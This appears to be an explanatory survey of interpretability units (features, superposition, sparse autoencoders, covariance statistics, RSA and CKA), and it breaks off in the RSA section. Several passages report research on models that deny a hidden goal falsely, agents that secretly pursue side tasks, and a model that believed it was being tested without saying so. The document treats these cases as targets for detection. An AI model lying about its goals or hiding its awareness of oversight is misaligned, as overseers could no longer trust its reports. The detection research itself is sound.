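# Second-order statistics and individual features as units of neural network explanation

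## Activations, features and second-order statistics

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer rewrites the list, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. These numbers result from training, and no engineer assigns them meanings, so researchers have to choose which units to use in their explanations. Early researchers often chose single neurons, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Later researchers turned to directions that span many neurons and to the geometry of whole populations of neurons.

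The choice of unit matters in practice when a model lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two fine-tuned models that deny having the same hidden goal when asked, one truthfully and the other falsely. A small classifier using only the models' activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The transcripts had the same structure, so the useful difference lay inside the models. The question is whether an explanation should describe that difference in terms of individual features or second-order statistics.

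A unit of explanation might be a direction in the activations, such as one for "deception". The simplest way to find one, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to subtract the average activation on honest answers from the average on deceptive answers. The unit might also be a pattern of relations, such as two quantities that rise together when the model lies but separately when it does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors of both kinds on agents that secretly pursue a side task. On most of the larger models, the scores were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, a detector that uses covariances scored 0.98 and an ensemble of linear detectors scored 0.89. That gap is suggestive, but it can't be attributed entirely to covariance, because the covariance detector also reads many tokens while each linear detector reads only one.

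### Directions and features

An activation is the vector of numbers x that one layer produces for one input or one token. If x has d numbers, it is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector w in that space, and the dot product w·x measures how far the activation extends along it. Stacking n activations as rows gives a table X with n rows and d columns.

"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third but acknowledge that it is slightly circular. Since then, usage has broadened. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: neurons, directions, entries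 in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the word to any internal representation of a human concept, including curved surfaces. Distinguishing the property from the vector avoids most of the confusion. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French, and a direction is one way the network might represent it.

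The linear representation hypothesis connects them. It holds that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_p w_p = Wz,

where z_j is the strength of feature j in this input and the columns of W are the p directions. The strengths can be complicated functions of the input; only the step from strengths to activation is linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to favour this format because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

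Deception is probably not one feature in this sense. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes (classifiers that read activations) on 16 kinds of deception and grouped them, along with controls, into five clusters by how closely their scores agreed. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and a few other kinds agreed strongly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The paper infers a small number of underlying "deceptive intent" directions. Agreement between scores is only indirect evidence for this, since two probes can rank texts the same way while reading different directions. The clustering does, however, count against a single direction for everything people call lying.

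### Superposition and interference

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network can therefore keep up to d features perpendicular, but if it represents more, some of their directions must overlap (restated in *Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The overlap can be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Most features are also absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are seldom active together.

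When they do meet, the result is interference. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

w_i·x = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) z_j.

The first term is the correct value. The sum is what the other active features add to it, each in proportion to its overlap with w_i. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives a small example in which rock, paper and scissors are three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −½. If only rock is active, with strength 1, a reading along paper's direction gives −½ instead of 0. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes that error. If rock and paper are both active with strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1, and the ReLU does not correct this error.

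Elhage and colleagues treat interference mainly as a problem that the network tolerates or filters out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also help. They trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their directions overlapped positively, so the presence of "December" pushed the reading of "Christmas" towards the right answer. Whether an overlap is harmful therefore depends on which features tend to be active together, and a list of directions does not include that information.

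### First-order and second-order statistics

A first-order statistic is an average of activations, such as the mean over all deceptive answers. A second-order statistic is an average of products of pairs of activation values. The most familiar example is the covariance matrix. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes how to compute it for network activations by subtracting the mean from every activation, multiplying each pair of coordinates together and averaging the products over the sample. Diagonal entries give the spread of each coordinate, and off-diagonal entries are positive when two coordinates rise and fall together. Skipping the subtraction gives the uncentred version, called the second-moment matrix.

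*Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a biological example of what averaging can miss. Some proteins bind to a strand of RNA only where a certain motif sits inside a loop. Suppose one coordinate of the activations responds to the motif and another to the loop, and compare two strands of two tokens each. In the first strand, the motif and the loop coincide, so the activations are (1,1) and (0,0). In the second, they lie apart, so the activations are (1,0) and (0,1). Both strands have the mean (½,½), but the average product of the two coordinates is ½ in the first and 0 in the second, which distinguishes the strand the protein can bind to from the one it can't. In small-scale tests on a genomic model, Goodfire's second-order summaries raised R², the share of variance explained, by 52.9% over plain averaging when predicting 39 genomic signals.

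Classes of text can also have equal means but different covariances, though equal means don't guarantee such a difference. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) considers a neuron whose activation stays steady on hate speech but varies widely on other text, which could produce this pattern. The paper found only a weak covariance difference between hate speech and other text. It was about a third the size of the difference between academic subjects and was not consistent across models.

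The matrix describes a single text if the average runs over the tokens of one sequence, and describes the layer if it runs over thousands of texts. Goodfire averages over one sequence, as does *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which applies the same kind of probe to language models that make forecasts.

### Four matrices

Researchers use "second-order" for at least four matrices, which compare different things.

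| Matrix | Size | What an entry compares | Effect of rotating the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Gram matrix, XXᵀ | n × n | two inputs, by the dot product of their activations | none |
| Second-moment matrix, XᵀX divided by n | d × d | two coordinates, by their average product across inputs | entries change |
| Feature Gram matrix, WᵀW | p × p | two feature directions, by their overlap | none |
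| Co-activation matrix, E[zzᵀ] | p × p | two features, by how strongly they are active together | none |

Papers name these matrices inconsistently. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, call the centred form of XᵀX the "feature covariance" and a matrix of the XXᵀ type the "token covariance". Prieto and colleagues use "feature covariance" for E[zzᵀ]. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls WᵀW the "interference matrix", which fits the formula for interference. Goodfire acknowledges that its "covariance pooling" does not subtract the mean, and reports that subtracting it brought no improvement.

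The linear model x = Wz ties the four together. Substituting it into the dot product of two activations, and into the average product of coordinates, gives

x_a·x_b = z_aᵀ (WᵀW) z_b  and  E[xxᵀ] = W E[zzᵀ] Wᵀ.

The first equation implies that two inputs can look similar because they share features, or because they have different features whose directions overlap. The second implies that two coordinates can be correlated because two features are active together, or because a single feature's direction has nonzero entries in both coordinates. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary, estimates W and z. Its reconstructions are imperfect, so the equations hold only approximately with those estimates.

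The two feature-level matrices can differ sharply, so looking at WᵀW alone can be misleading. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computed both for autoencoders trained on vision models. Standard autoencoders learned directions with little overlap across the dictionary as a whole, as measured by WᵀW, but often activated overlapping ones together on a given image. A redesigned autoencoder, which picks features one at a time to explain whatever remains unexplained, had more overlap across its dictionary but less among the features it used together.

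### A worked example

Take three inputs with the activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Then

XXᵀ = [[1,0,1],[0,1,1],[1,1,2]]  and  XᵀX = [[2,1],[1,2]].

The input Gram matrix has a row for each input. Its zero means that the first two activations are perpendicular, and its ones mean that the third has something in common with each of them. The other matrix has a row for each coordinate, and its off-diagonal 1 comes entirely from the third input, the only one for which both coordinates are non-zero. (Dividing by three would give the average.)

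The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, 3 and 1. An eigenvector of XᵀX is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the total squared length of the data along that direction. Here the diagonal (1,1) accounts for 3 of the total squared length of 4, and the perpendicular diagonal accounts for 1. The eigenvalues match because any table factors as X = UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. U has a row for each input, V has a row for each coordinate, and the columns of each are perpendicular unit vectors. Σ is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors. Multiplying out gives XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ, so both matrices get their non-zero eigenvalues from Σ².

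Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new first axis runs along (1,1). The activations become roughly (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). Every dot product between inputs is what it was, so XXᵀ is unchanged. XᵀX becomes

[[3,0],[0,1]].

Rotating the activations can remove the correlation between coordinates without changing the inputs or the dot products and distances between examples. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) use this fact as part of their argument for comparing networks through input similarities.

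The choice of axes matters more in some parts of the network than in others. Where a layer applies an operation like ReLU to each coordinate separately, the coordinates are special, and Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, has no privileged basis to a first approximation, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of work that Anthropic researchers first published in 2024. A single entry of a second-moment matrix for the residual stream therefore means little, but the matrix's eigenvalues and the directions of its eigenvectors relative to the data do not depend on the choice of axes.

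Centring also matters, and in this example it reverses the sign of the relationship between the two coordinates. The mean activation is (⅔,⅔), and subtracting it before multiplying gives [[⅔,−⅓],[−⅓,⅔]]. The uncentred matrix reflects the fact that both coordinates are positive on average, while the negative entries in the centred matrix show that an input above average in one coordinate tends to be below average in the other.

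The same activations can also be described with different sets of features. One reading has two perpendicular features, along (1,0) and (0,1), with both active in the third input. Their directions do not overlap, and they fire together once. Another reading gives the third input a feature of its own, along (0.71, 0.71), with strength 1.41. In this reading no two features fire together, and the new direction overlaps each of the others by 0.71. Both readings produce the same X, and so the same XXᵀ and XᵀX. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as a preference for few active features per input, or an experiment on what the network does with the third input.

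### Four positions

Researchers take four positions on which units should be used to explain a neural network. The first is that activations consist of individual feature directions, and explaining the network means finding these directions and saying what each one represents. The second is that the units are similarities between inputs, so what a layer represents is determined by which inputs it places close together and which far apart, regardless of the axes. The third, held by Ivanov and colleagues among others, is that the units are relations between features, because a list of directions leaves out how they are arranged, and that arrangement may itself carry meaning. The fourth starts from groups of features and curved surfaces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives each feature its own subspace, which may have several dimensions,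 and shows how an autoencoder can cover a single circle with many separate directions.

Many researchers combine these descriptions, but disagreement remains on three questions. The first is what each description loses, since very different sets of features can yield the same similarities. The second is whether geometry tracks behaviour. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, stretched the hidden layer of a small image classifier and built the inverse into the next layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations shifted by 0.13 on average. The third is which of these descriptions helps people detect or change behaviour such as deceiving users, complying with harmful requests, or emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task misbehaves broadly.

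## The view that individual features are the units

On this view, an activation is a sum of separate features. A layer has a very large number of features, but only a small fraction are active on a given input, and a person could in principle write down what each one means. Explaining a layer means finding its features, and explaining a behaviour means identifying which features were active and what later layers did with them.

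With x now standing for the input and h(x) for its activation, the linear representation hypothesis becomes

h(x) ≈ Σ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ,

where ρⱼ(x) is the same strength as zⱼ above. The formula is nearly empty on its own, because any d independent directions will reproduce any activation exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, add two conditions that give it content. At most K of the strengths are above zero for any one input, and some function can work out the strengths from the activation alone. If a model reads a headline about Djokovic crushing Nadal at Wimbledon, its activation should be enough to recover that the text concerns tennis, names both players, describes an event in England and reports a one-sided result.

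### The argument from superposition

The case for using units other than neurons began with neurons that seemed to have no single meaning. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the best-known case, an image-model neuron that was active for pictures of cats' faces but also for pictures of car fronts. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation in 2022. One of the small networks they trained had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. When many features were active at once, such networks represented only the most important ones. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them, in overlapping directions.

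A neuron in a network like this lies partly along many feature directions, so it responds to many unrelated things and can't be usefully labelled. The features still exist as directions, and because few are active at a time, it should be possible to identify the active ones.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, makes the last step precise. Suppose there are n possible features, at most k are active at once, and the activation has m numbers. If the directions are well spread, the activation determines all n strengths once m is on the order of

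k ln(n/k).

The number of dimensions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm appears because choosing which k of the n features are on takes about k ln(n/k) units of information. The directions are "well spread" if no combination of 2k or fewer of them comes close to cancelling out. If two different lists of k strengths produced the same activation, their difference would be a list of at most 2k strengths that produced zero, which this condition rules out.

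The argument depends far more on how few features are active at once than on how many exist. With a million features and 100 active at once, k ln(n/k) is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions has more than four times that many. Increasing the number of features to ten million would add only about 230. With a million features and 1,000 active at once, however, the figure would be about 6,900 and the layer would be too small.

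The theorem also shows only that a search through sparse combinations can find the features' strengths. Reading each feature with a single dot product is less accurate. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 1/64, so 100 active features of strength 1 disturb every reading by about 0.16. That error is tolerable for one reading, but among a million inactive features, the largest false reading would reach roughly 0.75 by chance, which is likely to be higher than the lowest reading among the 100 active features.

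### How a sparse autoencoder works

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, and for a trained network nobody knows them. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions and the strengths together, from activations alone. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the common designs in one form. For an activation h,

v = Eh + b,  z = g(v),  ĥ = Dz + c.

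An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. The encoder E takes one dot product per latent and adds an offset, and the function g then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder D multiplies each nonzero strength by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds up the products to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over many activations.

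Without a sparsity rule, the SAE could reconstruct activations almost perfectly with latents that mean nothing. Three such rules are common, and each suits concepts of a certain shape.

| Rule | Latents that stay active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | every latent above zero; the loss charges for the total strength | those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
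| JumpReLU | every latent above its own learned threshold; the loss charges for the number active | the same |
| TopK | the k largest, with no penalty | those that differ by angle and all need the same number of dimensions |

With a penalty, the loss becomes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzⱼ or something similar, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Designers usually hold the decoder's columns at unit length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making fewer latents active, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

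Hindupur and colleagues tested these SAE designs on synthetic data and real activations, and found that each missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions, including concepts that need several dimensions. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well but reveal different concepts in it.

The rock, paper and scissors directions show a more basic limit of the encoder. When at most two of the three are active, each with strength 1, every activation has only one explanation, but no encoder of the form above can get them all right. Rock's strength must come out as 1 whether or not paper or scissors is also active, so rock's row of E must give zero for both of those directions. Since the three directions add up to zero, that row also gives zero for rock and can't detect it. A slower method that searches for the best combination would not have this problem.

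### Labels, interventions and discovery

The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not labelled. To interpret a latent, researchers usually collect texts on which it is active, have a language model describe what the texts share, and check whether the description predicts the latent's behaviour on other texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, scoring each description on 100 texts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would be right about half the time. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Most descriptions at this scale were therefore informative but imprecise, and a description that fits the texts can still be wrong about how the latent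 affects the model's output.

Interventions test that second point. To change feature j alone, a researcher adds a multiple c of its direction wⱼ to the activation and runs the rest of the model. In an early experiment on GPT-2 XL, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* found that a single latent for anger steered the model better than a steering vector from earlier work, but the same approach gave mixed results for weddings. A note in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer well. Because of interference, adding c·wⱼ also changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with wⱼ.

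The third attraction is that an SAE needs no labels. A probe can find deception only if someone has thought of deception and gathered examples of it, whereas an SAE may turn up a property that nobody was looking for. Researchers have used this to study what changes inside a model during emergent misalignment. (For a property that someone has already labelled, an ordinary probe is the natural rival.)

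Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the model from Google, they found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower latent, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. About 11,000 of the Google model's 131,072 latents had a counterpart in the other model whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. The shared latents included ones for trade tariffs, half-angle identities in trigonometry and species of milkvetch. Two separately trained models are unlikely to share a latent for milkvetch by accident. Still, the matches cover only about 8% of the Google model's latents, or 21% at a looser threshold of 0.5.

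### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network has a single vocabulary of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same vocabulary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By that standard, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

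Training more SAEs with different seeds only slowly reduces the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that falls towards zero, so training more SAEs may never produce a complete set of latents.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to small groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but any single run seems to miss some interpretable latents.

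Some of the instability depends on the researcher's choices. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a larger k. SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. A stable result can still be wrong, however, because the method's own assumptions may leave little room for a different one.

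A related difficulty is that the latents an SAE finds depend on its size. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, and it split single latents into several others. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into scientist, Germany and famous person. In larger SAEs, several narrow latents often replace one broad one. Sometimes the broad latent remains but has exceptions. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" activates instead. This is called absorption, and it would be a problem for a latent for lying, which might not activate on a kind of lie that had its own latent.

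Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up activation space and reject the idea that it lists the features a model truly uses. How much this matters depends on what the SAE is used for. If someone has found a latent and checked by experiment what it does, the finding still holds even if another seed would have missed that latent. But some researchers hoped to check claims such as "this model will never lie" by listing every feature. An SAE's dictionary can't serve as that complete list, because more than half of it changes with the seed.

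### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept most of these observations but deny that they count against a single underlying vocabulary. They assume that one exists, consisting of M "atomic" features, with at most K active on any input and directions that satisfy the compressed-sensing condition. They then ask what else could describe the same activations.

In their first theorem, Peng and colleagues assume that the inputs cover every combination of K features thoroughly enough. They prove that no exact description can then use fewer than K active features per input, and that any exact description with a smaller vocabulary than the atomic dictionary must use at least 2K for some inputs. An exact description that matches the atomic dictionary in both vocabulary size and number of active features must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. They illustrate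 this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

Real SAEs are much too small to hold every feature, so the second theorem matters more in practice. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m latents, the right sparsity and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible will recover feature i whenever

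pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the vocabulary, starting with the most common features. On this account, two SAEs disagree mainly about the rare ones.

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from this and tested them with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. The first is that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of directions did so for one embedding model and 69% for the other, at the same 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. The second is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. The baseline was principal component analysis, which takes its directions from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. At most 15% of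 these matched, with a median of 1%. This result is useful for choosing between feature directions and second-order statistics because it shows that many SAE directions persisted when the data changed, while very few eigenvectors did.

The third and most surprising prediction is that a broad feature that splits as the SAE grows should return when the SAE grows further. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for pets, dogs and cats. It learns a blend that is active for all of them. With two latents, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, and neither is active for pets in general. With three, it learns separate latents for pet, dog and cat. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for texts that begin with the letter "a". In the smallest SAE, one latent detected at least 88% of the examples in each of four subgroups. At 2,048 latents, the best candidate detected all the "ah" texts but only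 24% of the "ab" ones. At 131,072, one latent again detected at least 93% of every subgroup. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents per text, so overly strict sparsity settings may cause much of the splitting that others have reported.

These results support the theory but don't settle the dispute. The theory predicts that "many" latents should persist but doesn't specify how many, and the theorem guarantees very few. If the shares fall off as 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of m. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant, whereas almost 3,000 persisted. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the result but not its size. The tests also used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream of language models as a next step. Their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose,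 because Peng and colleagues compared sizes and datasets, while Paulo and Belrose varied the seed and required the encoder and the decoder to agree on each match.

Feature directions are also less uniquely determined where features form hierarchies. If every text about dogs is also about pets, one can subtract any multiple of the pet direction from the dog direction, raise the pet strength to compensate, and reconstruct the same activations. Both latents are active on the same texts as before, so their labels still fit even though the dog direction has changed. A researcher who steers with the "dog" direction could therefore be adding dog, or dog with some pet subtracted.

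Both sides agree that common features are easier to recover than rare ones. In the nine-seed experiment, the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, though quite a few frequent latents also went unmatched. This is a problem for safety work because lying about a hidden goal is presumably rare in ordinary text. Neither the theorem nor the experiments give much reason to expect an SAE to recover a feature for it, unless the researcher trains the SAE on data in which such lying is common.

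### Going back to neurons

Another answer to the seed problem is to give up the learned dictionary but keep individual units. The neurons in the network's MLP layers (the blocks of a transformer that process each token separately) are one set of candidates that doesn't depend on a second round of training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and built a method for tracing circuits on them.

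Cammarata goes further and disputes the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find the original example, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, but now thinks the team misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

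*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer numbers for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation that has to name every neuron involved therefore gets longer as models grow, even while each neuron stays readable.

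Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge if a neuron has one meaning by its inputs or by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about a password cracker and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

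If these results hold up, the first half of the superposition argument is weaker than it looked in 2022, at least for MLP neurons. The second half may still hold elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The residual stream has no privileged axes, so anyone who wants individual features there still has to find their directions.

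### Where the laboratories stand

The large laboratories have lost more enthusiasm for a complete inventory of features than for the tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, September 2025), a survey with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations among the problems with current ways of decomposing networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

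Anthropic still uses SAEs. In the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, members of its fellowship programme call them a valuable tool and introduce a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. But Anthropic also has methods that don't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so that text replaces the sparse list of latents. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

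Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey first gave practical reasons for the change: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

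## The view that similarities between inputs are the units: RSA and CKA

An SAE trained with a new seed learns a partly different dictionary. Similarities between activations avoid this problem, which is one reason to use them as the units. Computing them requires no further training, so anyone who runs the same inputs through the same layer gets the same table of similarities.

The idea comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman pointed out that the mental representation of a square need not be square. It only has to be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for this match between the similarities among objects and the similarities among their representations. Their "second-order" refers to relations between relations, whereas in statistics it refers to averages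 of products. Both senses apply to the input Gram matrix, whose entries are similarities and also sums of products.

Neuroscientists testing a computer model of vision against brain recordings usually don't know which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or scanner voxel. Kriegeskorte and colleagues avoided this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) by comparing tables of similarities, which have one row and one column per input in every system. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used the method in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (2025) to compare 37 vision and language models with brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes. Vision models matched the geometry of two routes through the brain, one for scene layout and one for people and animals. Language models, which read captions of the scenes, mainly matched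 the route for people and animals.

Two networks trained from different seeds present the same matching problem, since neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other. Kornblith and colleagues popularised centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing such networks. Linear CKA is the same quantity as two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951 and the RV coefficient from 1976.

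### The two procedures

RSA compares two systems by running the same n inputs through both. In each system, it computes the dissimilarity between every pair of activations, for example the squared Euclidean distance or one minus their correlation. The resulting n × n table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so RSA keeps only the n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal. It then correlates the two systems' lists of entries, using either the values or their ranks.

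Linear CKA uses dot products. Subtract the mean activation in each network, so that every column of the tables X and Y averages zero, and form the input Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. If each matrix is written out as one long list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. The same score therefore reflects how strongly the neurons of one network covary with the neurons of the other.

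Suppose two small networks process four statements. In each network, the first neuron depends only on the statement's language and the second only on whether the statement is true.

| Statement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| true, English | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| false, English | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| true, French | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| false, French | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

The statements form a square in network A and a rectangle in network B. Statements that differ only in truth have a squared distance of 4 in both networks. Those that differ only in language have a squared distance of 4 in A and 16 in B, and those that differ in both truth and language have 8 in A and 20 in B. With the six pairs listed in the same order, the squared distances are (4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4) in A and (4, 16, 20, 20, 16, 4) in B. The RSA score is the correlation between these lists, which is 0.69. With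 ranks instead of values, it is 0.87.

For CKA, every column already averages zero, so the Gram matrices are

K = [[2,0,0,−2],[0,2,−2,0],[0,−2,2,0],[−2,0,0,2]]

L = [[5,3,−3,−5],[3,5,−5,−3],[−3,−5,5,3],[−5,−3,3,5]].

Multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding the products gives 80. The squared entries add up to 32 for K and 272 for L, so CKA is 80/√(32 × 272), or about 0.86. These scores are most informative when compared with other scores from the same inputs and the same measure, and none of them is a percentage of anything the networks share.

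### Rotating and stretching

Because rotation preserves every distance and dot product, both scores between network A and a rotated copy of it are exactly 1, even if no neuron in the copy corresponds to language or to truth alone. Multiplying all the activations by the same number also changes neither score. (Correlation distance, which many RSA studies use, is a partial exception. It subtracts each activation's average across neurons, so it does depend somewhat on the axes.)

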